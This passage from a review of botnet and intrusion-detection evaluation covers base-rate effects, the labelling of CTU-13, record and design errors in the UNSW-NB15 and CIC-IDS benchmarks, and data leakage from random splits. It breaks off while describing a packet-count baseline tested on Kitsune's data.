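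The number of bots in each botnet recording determined the base rate. The campus had 638 clients on the second day. If each bot's traffic were assigned to a different client, 0.6% of the clients would be infected with Rbot, or 41% with IRC-N. With the Rbot recording, BotMiner flagged all four bots and two clean machines, a precision of 67%.

These figures depend on two assumptions. Gu and colleagues treated the campus traffic as clean after checking it with two of their own earlier detectors, so an infected machine that BotMiner and both earlier detectors missed counted as a correct answer. The recordings of two botnets, IRC-N and Storm, also lacked the attacks that BotMiner needs for its second grouping, so they tested only half of the method. IRC-N contained only the botnet's command traffic, and Gu and colleagues assumed that BotMiner would have grouped the bots by their scanning. The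 Storm honeypots could not send spam, for legal reasons, so Gu and colleagues ran a full copy of Storm elsewhere, saw it send a great deal of spam, and concluded that the grouping would be easy.

### Changing the hosts as well as the ratio

Suppose a detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of clean hosts. On a trace with 50 bots and 50 clean hosts, it raises an average of 45 true alarms and 0.5 false ones, so its precision is about 99%. On a company network of 5,000 hosts with five bots, the same rates give an average of 4.5 true alarms and about 50 false ones, and precision falls to about 8%.

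The precision formula is all that correction requires, but the correction isn't enough when the hosts are of different kinds. The rates in the following example are invented for illustration. Suppose the test used 50 office computers and 50 copies of one bot. The company also has 300 servers, and the detector wrongly flags 15% of them because they contact many outside machines on a fixed schedule. A campus of the same size has 300 such servers and 1,695 student laptops, and the detector wrongly flags 4% of the laptops. The five bots on the campus run five different programs, which the detector catches 90%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the time.

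| Hosts | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: 50 office computers, 50 copies of one bot | 45 | 0.5 | 99% |
| Company: 4,995 office computers, 5 copies of the same bot | 4.5 | 50 | 8.3% |
| Company: 4,695 office computers, 300 servers, 5 copies | 4.5 | 92 | 4.7% |
| Campus: 3,000 office computers, 1,695 laptops, 300 servers, 5 copies | 4.5 | 143 | 3.1% |
| The same campus, 5 different bots | 1.8 | 143 | 1.2% |

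The evaluator could calculate the second row from the first, but the other rows require error rates for servers, laptops and other bots, which the test did not include.

Fifty clean hosts are also too few to establish a false-alarm rate of 1%. Even if none of them set off an alarm, the true rate could be almost 6% (the upper 95% confidence limit), which would mean nearly 300 false alarms at the company. The 50 bots provide less evidence than 50 different programs would, because a detector tends to catch or miss copies of one program together.

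Copies of the same bot also make BotMiner's task easier because it discards any activity group that contains only one machine. It is therefore much more likely to find five copies of one bot than five unrelated bots. Gu and colleagues excluded lone infections from their definition of a botnet, which is consistent with their aim, but a network operator would still want to find them.

### Problems with mixing and sharing

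*Challenges in Experimenting with Botnet Detection Systems* (Aviv and Haeberlen, 2011) reviewed 18 papers on botnet detection, including the BotMiner paper. Fourteen used overlay traces, and ten of those took their benign traffic only from academic networks. The median number of botnets in a test was four, and seven papers used only one or two.

Researchers relied on their own campuses because they could rarely get traffic from anywhere else. Even careful anonymisation sometimes fails to protect users' privacy. Organisations also regard details of their networks as business secrets, so a researcher has to negotiate with each one separately. Only two of the 14 papers used public recordings alone.

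This makes results from different campuses impossible to compare. If one detector wrongly flags 0.3% of hosts on one campus and another wrongly flags 1% on a different campus, the difference could come from the detectors, the users or the bots each team had. Separating these causes would require running both detectors on both recordings, which outsiders can't obtain. Only four of the 18 papers compared their results numerically with earlier work. Even with shared recordings, some comparisons would be unfair, because some detectors are designed for one organisation and others for a whole internet provider, and older detectors are at a disadvantage against newer bots.

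In an overlay trace, the evaluator knows which hosts have added bot traffic but not which of the others are clean. Campus traffic almost inevitably contains some infections, so an evaluator who gets an alarm on a background host would have to examine that machine to find out whether the alarm is false. This may be impossible if the traffic is old, anonymised or from another organisation. Aviv and Haeberlen cite TAMD, a detector that looks for groups of machines contacting the same unusual destinations. It found fewer of the added bots than its designers expected because some of the campus machines chosen to carry bot traffic were already contacting a different suspicious site. The designers could not investigate that site further because the background traffic was anonymised and lacked full payloads.

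The two halves of an overlay trace can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with infection:

- A campus may reassign addresses frequently, while honeypots keep theirs. A detector that follows addresses over time then sees unusually stable machines.
- Only one recording may contain encryption or the messages that administrators use to manage network devices. A learned detector can use that difference to separate the recordings.
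- Some spam bots check whether they are on a blacklist and take on other work if they are. A bot on a honeypot may therefore behave differently from one on an office computer.
- Researchers may remove a bot's harmful functions before running it, which also removes traffic that a detector would see in practice.
- Real machines often have several infections at once. None of the 14 papers described a test with more than one botnet in a trace.

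Celik, Raghuram and colleagues (2011), in *Salting Public Traces with Attack Traffic to Test Flow Classifiers*, ran a bot called Kaiten in a virtual network and mixed 50 of its conversations into 7,266 flows from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Replies arrived much faster in the virtual network, where packets had almost no distance to travel. Two of the classifiers' twelve features depended on timing, so the bot traffic might have stood out because of its faster replies alone.

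To test this, Celik and colleagues replaced the bots' reply delays with delays drawn at random from the real traffic. The effect on four classifiers was small and inconsistent. Two were unaffected, including a decision tree. Logistic regression, which classifies flows by a weighted sum of their features, found 46 of the 50 conversations instead of 49, but its precision rose from 67% to 73%. The fourth, a decision tree with logistic regression at its leaves, missed one conversation instead of none, and its precision fell from 94% to 90%. These classifiers hardly depended on the timing artefact, but they used only the first few packets of each flow, so the study doesn't show how much a detector that relies more on timing would lose. BotMiner uses flows per hour and bytes per second, and Celik and colleagues say its designers mixed in simulated bots without adjusting the timing.

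Aviv and Haeberlen thought that no team could solve these problems alone. In their talk on the paper, they described an ideal test in which the designer runs a detector live on academic, residential and corporate networks and receives a list of the infected hosts. To get closer to this ideal, they proposed a shared testbed modelled on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers. Institutions that contributed machines to PlanetLab could run experiments on everyone else's.

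In their sketch, each organisation would install a machine that receives flow records from its border routers but cannot send anything out, with its outgoing wires cut if necessary. Other members could send detectors to run on it. After a month, say, an administrator would inspect the results and release those that revealed nothing private. In return, administrators would get free reports from the newest detectors. They could rate how useful each one was, which would give researchers some idea of which alarms were true.

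The plan would let several detectors run on the same traffic in many kinds of network without moving the recordings, but it would not supply the list of infected hosts. Administrators would rate only the alarms they received, so infections that every detector missed would remain unknown. Because the plan relied on flow records, it would also exclude detectors that read payloads. Aviv and Haeberlen called the design a strawman, meant only to show that a solution was possible, and acknowledged that manual inspection would not work on a large scale.

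### Guidelines for experiments with malware

Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues (2012), in *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, turned concerns like these into guidelines. The team, which included Vern Paxson, had seen detectors that worked well in the laboratory do much worse on real networks. Their guidelines cover correct data, transparent reporting, realism and safety. They then checked 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 that had used running malware. These are some of the results for correctness, reporting and realism:

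| Practice | Papers to which it applied | Share that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure detection in real traffic without mixing in laboratory malware | 7 | 29% |
| Use different malware families for training and testing, if claiming to detect new ones | 8 | 0% |
| Balance the training data across families | 13 | 54% |
| Discuss or reduce artefacts | 36 | 28% |
| Measure false alarms on a real network | 20 | 50% |
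| Measure detection on a real network | 20 | 35% |
| Explain what caused the false alarms | 25 | 64% |

The median paper used eight malware families, and five papers used only one. In eight cases, researchers used university traffic only to measure false alarms, although their methods should also have detected infections there. Papers at the most competitive conferences were not noticeably better overall.

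Rossow and colleagues judged each paper only by what it reported and gave it the benefit of the doubt. A paper that broke a guideline could still have correct results. The researchers did not repeat any of the surveyed experiments, but they ran malware themselves to see how common some of the problems were.

Of 10,670 malware samples, 4,235 produced network traffic. In more than a third of the active families, at least one sample sent the laboratory's internet address, the virtual machine's hardware address, its Windows username or its exact Windows version in readable text. A detector trained on such payloads could learn to recognise these details instead of the malware's behaviour. Flow records leave out the text, but bandwidth limits can still affect their timing. Safety measures can also change the records. Some spam bots stopped working when the laboratory redirected their mail to a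 local server that accepted everything.

A large number of malware samples did not guarantee variety. In a collection of 44,958 samples, almost 80% belonged to 10% of the families, according to labels from the antivirus company Kaspersky. A detector could therefore catch almost 80% of the samples while missing most of the families.

A bot's behavior can also depend on its position in the network. Rossow and colleagues cite the Waledac botnet, in which machines behind a shared internet address mainly sent spam, while machines with public addresses relayed traffic for others. If an evaluator records Waledac on a publicly reachable honeypot and assigns its traffic to an office computer behind a shared address, the trace shows that computer relaying traffic for others, which it probably would not do.

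### CTU-13: real infections on a university network

García, Grill and colleagues (2014), in *An empirical comparison of botnet detection methods*, recorded bot traffic and other traffic together instead of mixing separate recordings. In 2011 they infected virtual machines connected to the network of the Czech Technical University in Prague and captured the bots' packets along with everyone else's at a university router. They limited the bots' bandwidth but did not block their attacks on outside machines, a choice they admitted might seem controversial.

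The resulting dataset, CTU-13, has 13 scenarios, each with one type of infection. They last from 16 minutes to 67 hours and cover seven bot families. Nine scenarios have one infected machine, two have three, and two have ten. All the infected machines ran Windows XP and had no ordinary users, so a detector might still recognise them by something other than their infection.

García and colleagues first labelled all flows "background". They then changed the label to "normal" for traffic from machines they knew and controlled, such as routers, proxies and their own laboratory computers. Finally, they labelled all flows to or from an infected address "botnet". In the five scenarios reserved for testing, background made up 90% to 96% of flows, normal traffic 4% to 6%, and botnet traffic 0.1% to 5%.

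They compared two detectors of their own with BotHunter, an earlier system that combines several signs of infection on one machine. BClus learns from labelled traffic, and CAMNEP combines eight anomaly detectors. They trained BClus on the other eight scenarios, which contained none of the bot families in the test. Rossow and colleagues had not found this separation of training and test families in any of the papers to which it applied.

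For scoring, García and colleagues divided each scenario into five-minute windows and counted addresses instead of flows. An infected address counts as detected if the detector flags it at least once in the window, and a normal address counts as a false alarm on the same condition. Because early detection is more useful, they multiplied the results for infected addresses in window n by a weight:

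weight = 1 + e^(−0.01n)

The weight starts at almost 2, falls to about 1.55 after five hours and approaches 1. They divided the weighted detections and misses by the number of infected addresses in the window, and the results for normal addresses by the number of normal ones. They then added up the windows and calculated the usual measures. The F1 scores were:

| Scenario | Bot and main activity | Infected hosts | BClus | CAMNEP | BotHunter | Always "botnet" |
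|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neris, spam | 1 | 0.48 | under 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| 2 | Neris, spam | 1 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| 6 | Menti, scanning mail servers | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| 8 | Murlo, scanning and password guessing | 1 | 0.14 | 0.08 | no detections | 0.67 |
| 9 | Neris, spam | 10 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.66 |

The last column is a baseline that calls every host a bot. It beat all three detectors in every scenario, although it would be useless on a real network. García and colleagues attributed this to the small amount of normal traffic, since they left background traffic out of the scores. But more normal traffic would not have lowered the baseline's score, because the scoring divides by the number of addresses in each class. This gives infected and normal hosts roughly equal weight, however many there are of each, so the baseline always has a precision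 of about 50% and an F1 of about 0.67.

The equal weighting also distorts the ranking. In scenario 8, BClus flagged the infected host about 10% of the time and normal hosts 34% of the time, so its alarms were worse than random. CAMNEP flagged the infected host about 5% of the time and normal hosts less than 0.1% of the time, yet BClus still has the higher F1 score. An operator with thousands of clean machines would much prefer CAMNEP, even though it misses most of the botnet activity.

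The weighted totals for infected hosts should be the same for every detector in a scenario, but BotHunter's are 1.3 to 1.7 times the others', which suggests they were calculated differently. BotHunter detected so little that this hardly affects the comparison. Its best result, in scenario 6, came from a list of known malicious addresses dated January 2013, more than a year after the recording, so some of the addresses may have been added only after the attack.

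García and colleagues invited other researchers to add their detectors' predictions to the shared flow files as an extra column. This would let researchers compare detectors on the same traffic without having to publish their code.

### Unlabelled background and present use

Stratosphere Laboratory's *Datasets Overview* (2015), from the group that maintains CTU-13, describes background as traffic whose nature nobody knows for certain. Because this traffic comes from real users, an evaluator can use it to test whether a detector copes with a busy network and to count the total alarms it would raise, but not to determine how many of those alarms are false.

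If a detector flags one infected host, one normal host and 40 background hosts, its precision could be anywhere from 2% (1 in 42), if all the background hosts are clean, to 98% (41 in 42), if they are all infected. An evaluator can report this range, or narrow it by investigating some of the 40. Leaving out the background hosts gives a precision of 50%, which describes only the labelled hosts. Similarly, the false-alarm rate on "normal" traffic describes only the routers, proxies and laboratory computers that García and colleagues controlled.

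Stratosphere Laboratory reports that thousands of studies have cited CTU-13 and that researchers still measure new methods against it. *TrafficInstruct*, a dataset paper from November 2026, notes CTU-13's separation of scenarios as a precedent for keeping the sources of training and test data apart. It also keeps CTU-13's three labels distinct when describing the dataset.

Other users have dropped the distinction between normal and background traffic. *CTU13 CSV Dataset*, a version on GitHub, labels traffic from every address outside its list of attackers as normal. If a detector found a real infection among the university's other machines, the detection would count as a false positive.

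*Botnet Detection on CTU-13 Using Lightweight Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses about 10.6 million flows, of which 2.48% are botnet traffic, and calls this share "real-world prevalence". But the share depends on how many machines García and colleagues infected, which bots they chose and how long the bots ran. The paper also gives 0.025 as the area under the precision-recall curve for random guessing, which is correct only if all other flows, including background, count as benign.

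Papers also differ in which flows they label as botnet traffic. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) tests a detector on 19,135 flows from a Neris recording and counts 646 as malicious. It treats the infected machine's other flows as background because they show no malicious behaviour, whereas García and colleagues labelled all of an infected machine's traffic "botnet". Two papers can therefore report detection rates for Neris in CTU-13 while counting different flows as attacks.

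## Simulated benchmarks and near-perfect scores, 2015 to 2026

A fully simulated network avoids CTU-13's problem of unlabelled background traffic, because its designers produce all the traffic. Since 2015, researchers have relied heavily on three datasets from such networks, UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and machine-learning detectors regularly score above 99% on them. Audits published from 2021 onward found many faulty records, highly repetitive attacks and a way of splitting the data that inflates scores.

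### Three generated datasets

Moustafa and Slay (2015) recorded UNSW-NB15 in a laboratory at the Australian Centre for Cyber Security. IXIA PerfectStorm, a proprietary traffic generator, produced both the benign traffic and nine types of attack. The network had fewer than 45 machines and the recording lasted 31 hours, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's catalogue entry, *UNSW-NB15*. Moustafa and Slay captured about 100 GB of packets and used two traffic monitors, Argus and Bro (now called Zeek), to turn them into records with 49 features. UNSW also distributes a training set of 175,341 records and a test set of 82,332.

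The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity produced the other two. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) describes how it made CIC-IDS2017. Attackers and victims were on separate networks that communicated over the internet. Software agents trained on real people's network activity imitated users browsing the web, transferring files, logging in over SSH and sending email. The institute chose its attacks from a 2016 McAfee report on the most common ones and ran each in a set period, mostly with automated tools. All the denial-of-service attacks except one distributed flood took place on a single day. The institute's program, CICFlowMeter, then turned the packets into flow records with about 80 features. The institute labelled these records using the addresses of the attackers and victims and the time of each attack.

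The agents' behaviour was less varied than this description suggests. Flood (2025) reports in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, that the file-transfer traffic consists of several thousand downloads of the same text file, a copy of Wikipedia's article on encryption.

CSE-CIC-IDS2018 repeated the approach on a larger network, over ten days of recording.

| | UNSW-NB15 | CIC-IDS2017 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
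|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 45 | 14 | 500 |
| Flows | 2.5 million | 2.8 million | 16 million |
| Types of attack | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Attacks as a share of flows | 13% | 20% | 17% |

The shares in the last row depend on the software that produced the records. *NetFlow v3 Datasets* (Luay, Layeghy and colleagues, 2025) offers another version of UNSW-NB15 with different flow features. That version has 127,639 attack flows instead of about 321,000, and attacks make up 5.4% of the total.

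### Popularity and reported scores

Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, call the scarcity of data a long-recognised obstacle to intrusion detection research. UNSW-NB15 and the two Canadian datasets were free, had newer attacks than KDD Cup 99 and, like it, came as ready-made tables. Once many papers had used them, researchers needed them to compare new results with earlier ones. Flood counted 3,264 Google Scholar citations by March 2024 for the paper that introduced the two Canadian datasets and 2,817 for the one on UNSW-NB15. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023), in *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets*, observed that papers on machine-learning detectors were multiplying at an unprecedented rate and that most followed the same pattern.

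Reported scores were nearly perfect. Campos cites a 2020 study in which a random forest reached an F1 of 0.997 on CIC-IDS2017, and a 2022 study in which a decision tree classified its UNSW-NB15 test data with 100% accuracy. In *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2025), Hossan, Rubel and colleagues reported 99.1% accuracy for a neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They called such detectors a "deployable improvement" but wanted tests on live traffic first. The network's false-alarm rate was about 2%. If one flow in a thousand were an attack, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be true, even if its false-alarm and miss rates stayed the same.

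### How one connection becomes a mislabelled record

Suppose an attacker tries a password on a website's login form during the period the designers set aside for this attack. The attacker's machine opens a TCP connection, sends the guess and receives a reply. The server then sends a FIN packet to signal that it has no more data to send. The attacker's machine acknowledges this and sends its own FIN, since a TCP connection ends only when both sides have sent one.

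CICFlowMeter closed its record of a TCP connection at the first FIN packet. The remaining acknowledgement and second FIN then started a new record, which Engelen and colleagues call a TCP appendix. The labelling rule used only the addresses and the time, so it marked both records as attacks, although the second contained only the end of the connection.

The same rule also wrongly labels a record as an attack when the attacker's machine opens a connection but sends no data, perhaps because the server has already crashed. A timed-out appendix can also cause CICFlowMeter to swap the source and destination of the next flow between the same addresses and ports. The rule may then label a real attack benign because the attacker no longer appears as the source.

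| Record | Contents | Original label | Better label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The guess and the reply, up to the first FIN | Attack | Attack |
| 2 | Leftover acknowledgement and second FIN | Attack | None, because it belongs to record 1 |
| 3 | A connection in which the attacker sends no data | Attack | Attempted attack |
| 4 | A second guess, recorded in the wrong direction | Benign | Attack |

A detector that flagged records 1 and 4 would catch both guesses without a false alarm. Under the original labels, it would score one true positive, one false positive and two misses, for a precision of 50% and a recall of 33%.

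### Audits of the records and labels

Engelen and colleagues found that TCP appendices made up 25.9% of all flows in CIC-IDS2017. They repaired the dataset from the original packets in two steps. First they corrected CICFlowMeter so it rejoined the appendices to their connections. Then they moved attack flows in which the attacker sent no data into a separate "attempted" category, except port scans, which don't need to send any. After each step they trained a random forest on 75% of the flows and tested it on the rest, counting attempted attacks as benign.

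| Attack | Flows, original | Flows, repaired | F1, original | F1, appendices rejoined | F1, attempted attacks moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTP password guessing | 7,934 | 3,973 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
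| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average F1, weighted by class size, was 0.99 at every stage and did not reflect these changes. The botnet score had been low because two out of three connections from infected machines to their command server had failed, and the records of those failed connections contain no botnet traffic. Other improvements are less certain, such as the one for cross-site scripting (an attack that plants a malicious script in a web page), which was measured on about seven test flows.

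Moving the attempted attacks makes sense for a detector that classifies each flow separately, since it can't distinguish an empty connection from a benign one that failed. An operator may still want to know about failed attacks. The paper's count of attempted flows, 447,362, appears to be a mistake. It equals the fall in benign flows after the first repair, whereas the totals for the attack classes imply only about 9,100.

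Relabelling could not repair the DoS Hulk attack. It should exhaust a web server by keeping connections open, but the version the institute used sent requests to close each one. This ineffective attack makes up over a third of the attack flows in the repaired dataset.

Two more audits followed in 2022. In *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) found duplicated and out-of-order packets. They also found attacks that the institute had carried out but not labelled, which corrupt both the training data and the scores.

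In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) found errors in the attack execution, features, documentation and labels of both Canadian datasets. They worked out the labelling rules from the data, corrected them and published them for the first time. In their code repository, *CNS2022 Code*, they instruct users of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 to delete one capture file because it repeats traffic from the previous day. They also provide scripts that keep the original label errors, so that others can measure their effect separately from that of the flow errors. Their version of the 2018 dataset has about 63 million flows, roughly four times as many as the original.

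### Design faults in seven datasets

Correct records can still come from a poorly designed simulation. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (*Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, 2024) looked for design flaws in the three datasets above and in ISCX 2012, ToN_IoT, Bot-IoT and CTU-13. They grouped each attack's flows by destination port and the bytes sent in each direction. They then picked a flow from each group, found its packets in the original recording and worked through a fixed list of questions. Flood's thesis gives the results for more than 65 attack types, under six headings.

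| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | Every denial-of-service attack in CIC-IDS2017 hit the same web page |
| Highly dependent features | In UNSW-NB15, two kinds of feature separate attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy |
| Unclear ground truth | The "Generic" attacks in UNSW-NB15, supposedly aimed at ciphers, are mostly domain-name traffic |
| Traffic collapse | Attackers in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 tried to guess passwords on a closed port |
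| Artificial diversity | More than 15% of TCP traffic in CIC-IDS2017 is retransmitted, against a usual maximum of 3% |
| Wrong labels | The labels in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 leave out whole stages of an infiltration |

In UNSW-NB15, attacks can be identified from the protocol and the time-to-live values, which also identified attacks in the 1999 DARPA data. These features seem to reflect which operating systems the machines ran, and the attacked machines ran a different mix of systems from the machines that received benign traffic.

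The denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 all requested the same page, so 97% of their flows had a reply of about 11,595 bytes. No benign flow had a reply of that size. Flood and colleagues compared LUCID, a neural network that uses ten features from each of a flow's first ten packets, with a random forest that used only three features per flow. Both had an F1 of 0.997. LUCID's extra detail may help on more varied traffic, but this dataset can't be used to test that.

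They also tested CADE, a method for spotting kinds of traffic that were missing from the training data. Its designers trained it on benign traffic and two types of attack from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then tested whether it recognised a third type as new. They had left each flow's timestamp among the features, although every attack took place in a narrow period. Flood and colleagues repeated the test with and without timestamps, on the original data and on the version that Liu and colleagues had corrected. The F1 scores were:

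| New attack | Original, with time | Original, without time | Corrected, with time | Corrected, without time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| DoS Hulk | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Flood concludes that performance fell severely in every set-up except the original one. The table supports this only for password guessing. For the other two attacks, correcting the data offset the performance lost by removing the timestamps, so the original labels and flow errors had obscured the fact that the detector worked on this benchmark.

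Flood and colleagues also reviewed 38 papers from security, networking and data-mining conferences. They found that almost all used the datasets as supplied, few looked at the packets, and none mentioned that some attacks had failed. One researcher judged what each paper assumed, and a second checked those judgments for a quarter of the papers. Because there were only four case studies, Flood calls them circumstantial evidence that the problem is widespread.

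### Holding out whole campaigns

Even when the labels are correct, a random split puts similar flows from the same attack campaign (a single run of an attack) in both the training and test data. The training data then contains information about the test data, which is called leakage. For example, the 13,832 password-guessing flows in CIC-IDS2017 come from two campaigns. A random 70/30 split puts about 9,700 of them in the training data and leaves the other 4,100 for testing.

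Campos measured the effect of splitting the data by campaign instead of at random. With a random split, a decision tree and a random forest both reached the usual F1 of 0.997 on CIC-IDS2017. Campos then tested on each campaign in turn after training on all the others. The datasets do not identify campaigns, so Campos approximated some of them by day. The main models were random forests and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

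The table shows the best results for binary classification, in which a model only has to separate attacks from benign traffic. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the other published figures.

| Dataset and test | Best model | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, random split | Decision tree | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.1% |
| CIC-IDS2017, campaigns held out | XGBoost | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 | 3% |
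| Corrected CIC-IDS2017, campaigns held out | XGBoost | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 | 0.3% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, campaigns held out | Random forest | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.767 | 14% |

On the original 2017 data, the best model missed more than half of the attack flows. Liu and colleagues' corrected version of the data restored most of the lost performance.

On UNSW-NB15, by contrast, a random forest still had a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of benign flows correctly passed) of 99.3%. Each of the four parts into which Campos divided this dataset contains all nine types of attack, all produced by the same generator. Holding out one part therefore leaves patterns typical of the generator in the training data.

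Identifying the type of attack was much harder. The random forest's balanced accuracy on UNSW-NB15 fell to 38.2%, and it confused several rare attacks with a larger class called "Exploits". On CIC-IDS2017, one model correctly identified none of the infiltration flows and only 0.5% of the password-guessing flows. Training a separate model for each attack raised the detection rate for distributed denial-of-service attacks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from 0.2% to 68.4%, but about half of the alarms from the model for those attacks were false.

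Models detected cross-site scripting fairly well in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, even though the attack consists of text in a web page and flow records contain no text. Campos suspects the models learned some peculiarity of how the institute simulated the attack.

### Transfer between the 2017 and 2018 datasets

Campos also trained models on one Canadian dataset and tested them on the other. The two datasets share features and many attack tools but come from different networks. AdaBoost is an older method that also combines a series of simple models.

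| Training data | Test data | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | AdaBoost | 0.877 | 0.367 | 0.517 | 7% |
| 2017 | 2018 | Random forest | 0.897 | 0.683 | 0.776 | 11% |
| 2017 | 2018 | XGBoost | 0.996 | 0.235 | 0.381 | 0.1% |
| 2018 | 2017 | AdaBoost | 0.325 | 0.633 | 0.430 | 32% |
| 2018 | 2017 | Random forest | 0.538 | 0.401 | 0.459 | 8% |
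| 2018 | 2017 | XGBoost | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.274 | 21% |

None of these models comes close to the scores from random splits. XGBoost, the best model when Campos held out campaigns from the 2017 data, missed more than three quarters of the attack flows in the 2018 data.

Campos observes that precision was much lower when the models were trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data than the other way round. For the random forest, this is mostly because attacks made up only 20% of the 2017 test data, compared with 58% of the 2018 test data. Its false-alarm rate was slightly lower on the 2017 data, whereas the other two models raised far more false alarms there.

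### What the drop from 0.997 to 0.596 measures

Campos attributes the drop mainly to leakage, but the stricter test also changed what the models had to detect. The denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 came from five tools, and each tool counted as one campaign. When Campos held out a campaign, the model had to detect attacks from a tool missing from its training data. Similarly, when a model was tested on SSH password guessing, the only password guessing in its training data was over FTP. Denial-of-service and password-guessing attacks make up 48% of the attack flows.

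Port scans make up another 29%. Campos merged them with infiltration, which has only 36 flows in the original data by Engelen and colleagues' count. A model tested on the scans therefore had almost no related examples to learn from. Botnets and distributed denial of service also have only one campaign each.

The models were tested on a mixture of new runs and new tools. Campos acknowledges the unfamiliar tools and regards them as a conservative test of whether a model can recognise a category of attack. That is reasonable for a detector meant to catch new attacks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of leakage. An evaluator could do that by holding out one of several runs of the same tool. The transfer results also suggest that tools missing from the training data affect performance. The random forest trained on the whole 2017 dataset had an F1 of 0.776 on the 2018 data, slightly above the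 0.767 of the best model trained on other 2018 campaigns.

The two tests also differed in other ways. For the random split, Campos left the classes unbalanced and mostly used default settings. For the campaign test, Campos discarded some benign training flows, limited the depth of the trees and reported results for several depths. F1 on the 2017 data ranged from 0.289 to 0.596, depending on the model and depth.

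The recovery to 0.949 on the corrected data also has several possible causes. Campos kept only successful attacks from that version, which removed some of the most ambiguous flows. The merged class of scans and infiltration also grew from two campaigns to three and gained about 72,000 flows. If the added flows are the attacks that the original labels missed, the model could now learn about scans from one campaign and be tested on another. With the original labels, it would have learned that those flows were benign. Better labels would then account for much of the improvement, partly because they gave the model a training example it had lacked.

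For CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Campos also cut the benign flows from about 13.5 million to 2 million before running any tests, which raised the share of attacks from 17% to 58%. If the random forest's detection rate of 68.6% and false-alarm rate of 14% stayed the same, its precision on the full dataset would be about 50%, not the published 87%. On a working network with one attack in every thousand flows, it would be about 0.5%.

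### The case for public benchmarks

Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that public labelled datasets have been underused because most researchers use each one only to repeat the same test. Combining datasets lets a researcher without access to a working network check whether a detector copes with a different network, as Campos did with the two Canadian datasets.

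Public data also made the audits possible. Engelen and colleagues could rebuild the flow records because the institute had published the original packets, the addresses and the approximate attack times. Outsiders can't do this with the private campus recordings used in many botnet studies, so similar errors there could go unnoticed.

Benchmarks are useful for controlled comparisons, such as measuring the effect of one feature. When two detectors run on the same repaired records with the same split, different traffic can't explain a difference in their scores. The test must be hard enough to separate the detectors. On the corrected 2017 data with whole campaigns held out, Campos's binary models had F1 scores from 0.797 to 0.949, whereas several methods scored within a few thousandths of one another on random splits. Researchers also have to state which version of the data they used, because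 papers that remove different errors are no longer using the same benchmark.

Flood considers imperfect datasets adequate for some tasks, such as identifying a machine's operating system from its traffic. To make CIC-IDS2017 more varied, Flood generated denial-of-service traffic with 60 combinations of web-page size and attacker bandwidth and added it to the dataset. On a scale where 1 means that flows within a group are nearly identical, the new attack scored 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the original DoS Hulk traffic. An evaluator can train a detector on some of these combinations and test it on others, which a single recorded attack does not allow.

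## Tests of what high-scoring detectors had learned, 2021 to 2026

Audits of the public benchmarks found accidental regularities, such as the size of one web page, that are enough to tell attacks from benign traffic. A detector that scores highly on such data may have relied on those regularities rather than learned something that would hold on another network. Since 2021, researchers have tested for this by comparing detectors with trivial methods, examining trained models, and running detectors on traffic from a different network or a later year.

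### Counting packets

Kitsune, an anomaly detector that Mirsky and colleagues published in 2018, keeps 115 statistics on recent traffic and updates them with every packet. Twelve small autoencoders learn to reconstruct these statistics for benign traffic, and a final autoencoder turns their output into an anomaly score. One of Kitsune's test recordings covers 119 minutes on a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine smart devices. A simulated infection with Mirai, malware that takes over poorly secured devices and adds them to a botnet, begins more than halfway through the recording.

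Arp and colleagues plotted the number of packets in each ten-second interval of this recording. When the attack began, after 74 minutes, the count changed so sharply that it alone was enough to detect the attack. All benign activity also seemed to stop then, although the same devices were still on the network. The researchers suspected that the recording combined separate observations.

They then built a detector that used only the packet count. It applies the boxplot method, a textbook way of finding outliers. Let Q1 and Q3 be the counts that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the attack-free windows. The normal range is:

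Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) to Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

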